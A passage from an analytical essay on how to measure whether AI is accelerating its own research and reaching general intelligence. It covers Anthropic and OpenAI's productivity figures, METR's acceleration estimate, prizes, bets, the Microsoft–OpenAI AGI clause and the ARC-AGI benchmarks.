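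On this scale, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It doesn't mean that Claude decides what the company should investigate. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is still striking. But Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages, so the figure depends heavily on how it divided the work into tasks and judged each one.

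OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own, though this figure only measures how long the agents ran and doesn't show how much they achieved.

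OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher, not just an intern, by March 2028.

### The bottleneck calculation

OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest. Anthropic makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If *f* is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, then:

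total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% of the original time, which makes it about 1.56 times as fast. If coding had been 80% of the work, the project would be about 3.6 times as fast.

| Share of the work that gets faster | That part 10 times as fast | That part 100 times as fast | Limit, if that part takes no time |
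| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI has made one part of a project ten times as fast, speeding up that part further saves little time unless it was originally nearly all of the work. In the 40% example, coding now takes up about 6% of the remaining time. The project's speed then depends mostly on the other work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and deciding what the results mean.

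Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

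The formula is too simple in two ways. It assumes that the parts of the work stay the same, but researchers who can write code with almost no effort may choose experiments they would never have tried before. It also assumes that AI can't speed up the remaining 60%. It could, and Anthropic has begun to do this with an automated reviewer that checks every change to its code. The limits in the table therefore hold only until AI takes over more of the work.

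Researchers disagree about how much the slow part of AI research limits overall progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall AI progress would double if researchers did their own work about five times as fast. Anthropic had reported a median estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from 130 of its research staff in March, though it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood puts that required gain at about 40 times.

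Under the formula, a fivefold gain in researchers' productivity doubles progress if their labour accounts for 62.5% of the time, and a 40-fold gain does so if it accounts for about 51%. The required gain rises steeply as the share falls because, at 50%, no productivity gain could double progress. Nobody knows the real share to within ten percentage points, so a productivity figure alone is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

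### METR's estimate for Anthropic

It may be better to measure progress directly and then ask how much of it is due to AI. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

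METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*). Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

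The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, AI alone would have made it about 1.24 times as fast.

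Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic has cautioned that developers can overestimate such gains, but a true 12-fold gain would still be consistent with METR's estimate. By the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold gain in labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast if labour is about 48% of the work. With that share, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would already have made progress 1.57 times as fast, so tripling their productivity would have added very little.

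METR's result is stronger evidence than the companies' own counts because it measures how quickly the models improve, regardless of who wrote the code. It also changed some minds. Todd had earlier judged that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also notes that only six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

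There are good reasons for caution, some given by METR itself. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* ("Anthropic almost doubles the speed of its model development") reports two further problems. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first problem matters most for comparing AI with people, because a system that improved only at easily checked tasks would get much the same scores.

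Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

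That is a reasonable defence, but Anthropic's earlier reporting shows why access to private reports matters. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was literally accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

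### How far this is from Good's machine

Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it. METR reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so readers cannot check its reasoning.

The acceleration so far has come mostly from people using AI as an assistant. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Those contributions depend on judgement about what to try next, which is harder to test than speed. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful turn. It gave models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos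 Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time.

Those were moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the same kind of judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are useful for catching mistakes, but these results are poor evidence that they could replace the researcher. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a similar weakness. They did the engineering well but settled too early on poor ideas.

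Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI, that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress without ever having a researcher's judgement. The argument is convincing about speed but less so about removing people altogether, because someone still has to decide which of many possible fixes deserve scarce computing power, and a wrong decision about a large training run is expensive.

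Good's intelligence explosion also requires gains to keep growing faster than the difficulty of further progress. One doubling of the rate of progress could be the start of that, or it could equally be the one-time increase that the bottleneck formula predicts when AI speeds up about half the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. It adds that the available evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

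Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest measures that don't depend on benchmarks in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour. If machines were replacing researchers, that share should rise, whatever the staff believed about their own productivity. It would also rise if chips became more expensive, so an observer would need to know chip prices and how many researchers the company employed.

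## Prizes, bets and contracts with written conditions

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that choose what to measure and what to publish. One way to avoid this problem is to write down in advance what a machine must do and who will judge the result. People have tried this in contests, prizes, a public bet and a contract between two of the largest companies in AI.

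### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems, worth up to seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 within the same time limit. That was the minimum score for a gold medal, which about one in ten contestants received. Neither model solved the sixth problem, and five students got full marks.

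The Olympiad's own coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions and then published them. OpenAI's score is probably right, since any mathematician could read the proofs, but it is the company's claim rather than an official grade. Even the official grade covers only the written solutions, and Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers could not verify how much computing power the systems had used or whether people had helped them.

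A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard under much easier conditions. People translated the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Keeping to the students' format in 2025 removed both advantages.

Identical rules equalise the questions, the time limit and (with official grading) the marking, but not the amount of work done within the time limit. Terence Tao pointed out that a team of six students would do far better if its leader let them all work on the same problem together, handed in only their best answer, and quietly withdrew the team when none of the answers was good. A company can do all of this with copies of a model. DeepMind's model explored many lines of argument at once, and a system that ran 1,000 of them for four and a half hours would fit 4,500 hours of work into the session.

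The comparison is also with school students. The problem setters choose problems that a gifted teenager can solve in an afternoon, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine is better than a research mathematician.

### A Nobel Prize for building AlphaFold

In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold 2, a neural network. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and a public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

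The best evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy came from CASP, a contest held every two years under conditions fixed beforehand. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, where roughly 90 counts as comparable to an experimental result.

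The Nobel committee, by contrast, was judging people's contribution to chemistry. The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share a prize, but the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 had more than 30 authors. Critics of using prizes as a test say that prizes reward persons, fashion and luck. They could point to the 2024 physics prize, which went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on neural networks that some physicists doubted was physics.

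These faults matter more when work hasn't won a prize than when it has. A committee that honours three people a year passes over much excellent work, so the lack of a Nobel Prize is hardly any evidence against a machine. Winning one is good evidence that the work was important, but it doesn't show how much of the work the machine did. King classes AlphaFold as a predictor with no scientific autonomy, because people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

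### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. "Turing" refers to the further aim that other scientists should be unable to tell the AI's work from that of the best human researchers.

King believes that progress is ahead of schedule, but grants that no existing system has the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist. On his scale of autonomy, a level 1 system does a single bounded task, a level 3 system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have set, and a level 5 system identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods without human intervention. He stresses that autonomy and merit are separate, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level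 5 system may produce rubbish.

Other researchers have described the challenge differently, and some versions are easier to meet than others. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) describes it as making a discovery in the biomedical sciences. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), the AI coordinates a group of people and computers and might be a co-recipient of the prize. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) proposes a "Nobel-Turing Test" that a "hybrid human-agent team" could pass, though it also requires an interpretation of the findings that changes how the field thinks. This version is far easier to meet, because a team of people with a good enough tool might pass it. Hassabis and Jumper came close in 2024. People who complain about moving standards usually mean that sceptics have raised them, but enthusiasts can also lower them.

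"Worthy of a Nobel Prize" is also hard to judge because the committee gives its prizes to people, and nobody has said who else would decide whether a machine's discovery was worthy. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* also warns against taking the comparison with Turing's game too far, because the discoveries that automation makes possible are often unlike the ones people make by hand. A machine could therefore be very valuable to science without producing anything that resembles a laureate's work.

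*“Turing Tests” For An AI Scientist* (2024) avoids having to judge whether a discovery is worthy by using seven that people have already made, including the heliocentric model, in which the planets go round the sun. Everyone agrees on the right answers and their importance. The AI has to reach each discovery using only a defined set of data or tools. But it must not have learnt the answer in training, which rules out any language model trained on ordinary text, since so much of that text takes it for granted that the earth orbits the sun.

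### The Clay Institute's million dollars

The prizes for the Millennium problems have much more exact conditions. Under the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022), a proposed solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and the solution must win "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute alone decides whether a solution has won that acceptance, and it does not explain its decisions.

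The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and Clay awarded him a Millennium Prize for it in 2010, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) recounts. He turned the prize down, partly because he thought the American mathematician Richard Hamilton deserved as much credit. Clay has awarded no other Millennium Prize.

When Clay announced the prizes in 2000, the French mathematician Alain Connes said that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. Clay now has to decide what to do about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in December 2026 that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". He added that the institute had not decided, according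 to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

Each of the three conditions fits this proof badly. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete, readable account by December. If Clay keeps to its rules, it therefore can't award the prize before December 2028. The two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find mistakes, but Lean's checkers took a day to check the proof. "General acceptance" used to mean that experts had followed the argument and believed it, but now they can believe it without having followed it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), James Maynard told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, although he also says that nobody fully understands it. Clay will have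 to decide whether its rule requires experts to follow the proof or only to believe it.

Clay's decision about the money will be weak evidence about Claude. If it pays Alpöge, the reason may only be that somebody had to receive the cheque, much as a patent names a human inventor because the law requires one. Paying nobody would not make the proof any less correct. Bridson's own opinion is a stronger endorsement of AI's ability than any award could be. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* ("Who will get the prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician or the AI?") reports his view that people should no longer underrate AI's raw intellectual ability compared with their own.

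The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that such a proof is mathematics at all. In The Observer, she compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest "in the name of mountaineering". The analogy works if the prize rewards how a solution is reached, but Clay's published conditions require only a correct solution and don't mention how it was found. A prize for mathematical understanding would need different conditions, such as a lecture followed by questions.

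The delay is a more practical objection. By the end of 2028, the version of Claude that worked on the proof will be more than two years old, so a verdict on it will be of little use for judging what the newest systems can do.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet in December 2024 that has a firm deadline. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

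1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
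7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize quality, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality.
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. An ordinary bet at these odds would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 people put his chance at 17% in January 2025 (Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice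 of charity.

The terms deal with several problems that other tests leave open. Ten unconnected systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. Each task should be feasible at a modest cost, which the bettors suggest is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Judges whom both men accept will decide, and they may count a task that AI could do even if nobody has tried it. The tasks come from lists that Marcus had published earlier, which prevents the complaint that the optimist picked an easy test.

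Task 10 has the clearest case for being met as of December 2026, because models have since put long research proofs into Lean. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the task was set up, the bettors limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries and suggested 20 successes out of 20 as the standard. A few impressive examples would not meet that standard, but it looks within reach. The film, novel, obituary and legal tasks are probably within reach too, provided the system checks its facts and citations against reliable sources. The game task depends on learning through play, which none of the proofs or papers required. The coding task is hard to judge because it requires "bug-free" code, which programmers themselves rarely achieve in a program of that length.

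Even if the judges pass all seven of these, Brundage still needs at least one of the three prize-level tasks, which are the vaguest. The strongest candidate is a scientific discovery. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needed little expert help with the mathematics, but it completed a programme that people had begun, so it is hard to call paradigm-shifting. For the books and screenplays, the judges could mix machine-written manuscripts with shortlisted human ones and ask former prize jurors to rank them blind, as Google's engineers did with chip layouts.

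The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. It is doubtful that fewer than eight would show that it had not. An ordinary adult can do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four test the limits of the most proficient people. An AI that could do everything a typical professional does would match people across most intellectual work but still lose the bet.

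### The clause about AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft's right to sell OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too loose to settle a dispute between two companies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to make the definition more exact.

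In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

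Profit is a poor sign of intelligence, although it is easier to check. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everybody needs, while the owner of a machine more capable than any human might earn nothing from it because of strong competitors or a decision to give it away.

OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to object. The panel was a sensible way to handle this conflict of interest, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would sit on it or what evidence they would use.

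That arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026). OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) ("OpenAI and Microsoft bury the AGI contract before AGI even exists") reports that there is no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon, so the companies did not drop the clause simply because they couldn't define AGI. Still, both had good lawyers and strong reasons to want a workable definition, and they chose fixed dates instead.

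### Two proposals for better conditions

King's conditions for a discovery that would meet the Nobel Turing Challenge include novelty, a causal contribution by the AI, documented autonomy, verification and repeatability. He also wants every scientific claim to come with a machine-readable record that lists the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, and separates what people did from what the system did. Mathematicians and biologists lacked such a record in the disputes over OpenAI's proof and Claude's enzyme system.

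The 2024 chemistry prize shows how the conditions work in practice:

- *Novelty.* AlphaFold passes. In the 2020 contest it predicted structures that nobody had published.
- *Causal contribution.* This depends on what the discovery was. The network produced the structures, but people invented the network, and the Nobel committee honoured the people.
- *Documented autonomy.* AlphaFold fails. There is good documentation, and it shows a system doing one task that people had defined, roughly level 1 on King's scale.
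- *Verification.* It passes easily, since independent assessors compared its predictions with laboratory measurements.
- *Repeatability.* It passes again. DeepMind released the code in 2021, and other scientists can run it.

Nobel Prize-winning work in which AI was indispensable would not meet the challenge, which seems right. The Riemann proof would do better on causal contribution and could not be better verified. But it would also fall short on documented autonomy, because Alpöge chose the approach and outsiders have not seen the records of his sessions with Claude.

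These five conditions don't cover cost or specify which humans the AI is compared with, so a discovery could meet all of them without showing that the AI was better than a good research group with the same budget.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes scoring definitions of AGI on five criteria for how well they could settle a public dispute, and auditing who is behind each one. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions of access and effort, and the answers largely determine whether an AI qualifies.

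As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones uses six approaches to defining AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025. The claim would pass only under the approach that measures performance on tasks. It would not pass under three others: a ladder of capability levels, a profile based on psychological theories of human abilities, and a measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. An economic definition gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the sixth approach does not allow yes-or-no answers. The evidence is now old, so the verdicts might change, but the approaches could easily still disagree because they measure different things. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says that others still need to test whether they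 would reach the same scores.

The audit is the more useful half for prizes, bets and contracts. It covers who wrote the conditions, who has an interest in the result, who certifies it, who checks it from outside and who may change the rules. Applied to three of the cases above, it gives:

| | Clay prize | Marcus–Brundage bet | AGI clause, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the conditions | Clay | Both bettors, from Marcus's lists | OpenAI and Microsoft |
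| Who has an interest | The solver | Both bettors | OpenAI in a yes, Microsoft in a no |
| Who certifies | Clay | Judges both men accept | OpenAI |
| Who checks from outside | Journals and other mathematicians | Anyone the judges consult | An expert panel |
| Who may change the rules | Clay | Both bettors | OpenAI and Microsoft |

The last row mattered most for the clause. An independent panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but the two companies could still abolish the panel.

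King's conditions suit a claim about a single discovery, while the audit suits a general claim such as "this system is AGI". A company that announced a discovery as proof of AGI would need to satisfy both.

### Conditions that hold still

The party making a claim often chooses the test as well. OpenAI picked its own graders for the Olympiad, and a company with a new model can look through dozens of contests for one that it wins. A company can't do this if somebody else writes the conditions before the result exists. Such conditions also keep sceptics from changing the test afterwards. Connes's remark about computers is on record, and so is the wording of the Riemann hypothesis, which Clay chose as a million-dollar problem when no machine could attempt it.

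Written conditions are a strong reply to the charge that sceptics keep moving the standard, but the reply is only as strong as their wording. Marcus and Brundage amended two of their ten tasks, one because of Litt's concerns. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules stayed the same for years, but its president now wonders how they apply.

Meeting a fixed condition can also prove less than people expected, as beating the world chess champion did. People can reasonably agree in advance on what counts as meeting the condition, but how much that proves may still depend on how the machine did it.

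Marcus agreed with Brundage that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so he can't easily say in 2028 that the tasks never tested it. But he can still argue that an AI's screenplay wasn't good enough for an Oscar.

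## ARC-AGI and the view that intelligence is learning

One of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet is to learn a new video game within minutes or hours. Unlike the other nine, it requires the machine to acquire a skill during the test instead of displaying one it already has. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that only tests of this kind can show intelligence. If he is right, even an excellent proof or chip layout is weak evidence that the machine that produced it is intelligent.

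### Skill that money can buy

Chollet points out that engineers can make a machine better at a task without making it any better at learning. They can build in knowledge about the task, which he calls priors, or they can supply more training data. With unlimited amounts of either, they can give the machine any level of skill.

Chollet gives the example of a program that stores a vast number of situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action paired with it. Such a program could master any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data, although it has almost no power to generalise. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were similar in principle. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of the battle game Dota 2 and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100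 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Like Davis on exams, Chollet thinks skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learnt it and could probably learn many other things. He concludes that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of learning new skills across a broad range of tasks.

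He answers the complaint about the "AI effect" the same way. In his view, sceptics who refuse to call a chess program intelligent are not moving the standard, because the intelligence was that of the researchers who wrote the program. A program that only records an engineer's solution is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to write down a proof.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is based on algorithmic information theory, a mathematical theory of complexity, but a simplified version is:

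intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task demands beyond what the system has already encountered. If two systems reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, but one has 2 units of priors and experience and the other has 200, the first scores 100 times as high.

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, and for comparisons with people, Chollet chooses tasks that people can do. He doubts that human intelligence is universal and compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and are flexible enough to swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they would be useless on Venus.

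*On a measure of intelligence (2024)* accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. This doubt is reasonable, because a mathematician who learns slowly but after thirty years proves a theorem that quicker colleagues failed to prove has surely shown intelligence too.

Chollet's argument is also weaker when the achievement is solving an open problem than when it is winning a game. Nobody could have trained Claude on proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, because there weren't any. Claude's proof therefore took more than finding the nearest stored answer, but it doesn't show how efficiently Claude learns, because Claude had learnt from a great deal of other mathematics and had an expert partner. A company attacking an open problem can still buy computing time, and Chollet treats efficient use of computing as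 separate from his main definition.

### Coloured grids and games without rules

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one ARC-AGI puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that yellow fills every area the lines completely enclose. The solver has to work out this rule and apply it to a new grid, filling the closed shapes and leaving any shape with a gap unfilled. The puzzles draw only on knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as counting and recognising objects. Memorising answers helps little, because each puzzle has its own rule and the official scores come from puzzles that the organisers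 don't publish.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every one. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that each puzzle is within ordinary people's reach, but not that one ordinary person could solve them all.

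ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to work this out by trying things and watching what changes.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the organisers compare the AI with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

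score = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%. Only actions that change the game count, so the AI can think for any length of time between them. Counting actions puts part of Chollet's definition into practice, because it measures how much experience of the game the player needed.

The organisers also planned to stop an AI once it had taken five times as many actions as the person. Under that limit, a finished level earns at least 4%. A system with an overall score of 0.5% must therefore have failed to finish at least seven-eighths of the levels, with later levels counted more heavily.

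### From almost nothing to 100%

Leading models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by Chollet, runs the tests. It reports that by December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, and the winner of a public competition with a tight limit on computing had reached 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

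ARC-AGI-3 went the same way in about eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

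ARC Prize later put the best score at launch slightly higher, at 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize now reports scores from more than one harness.

In July, Alberto wondered in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that could help with open mathematical problems could fail at games that he and his readers would beat fairly easily. Within two months, the failure had turned out not to be a permanent limit.

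The same results also give reason for caution about what the tests measure. In October and November, two smaller models scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, more of that ability should have carried over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. These scores support Aguilera Briones's warning that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

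### Crediting the model or the harness

Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same games, but with different harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory features. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so that the model can still use its earlier work.

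TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's score to the software around the model. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also rightly objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

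But TNW's headline goes too far. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games and only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. If a person played much better with a normal memory than when they forgot everything but a page of notes after each move, nobody would say the memory had solved the game instead of the person.

Memory alone isn't enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar features in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls this a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. Either way, Astra did far better than Sol with much the same help.

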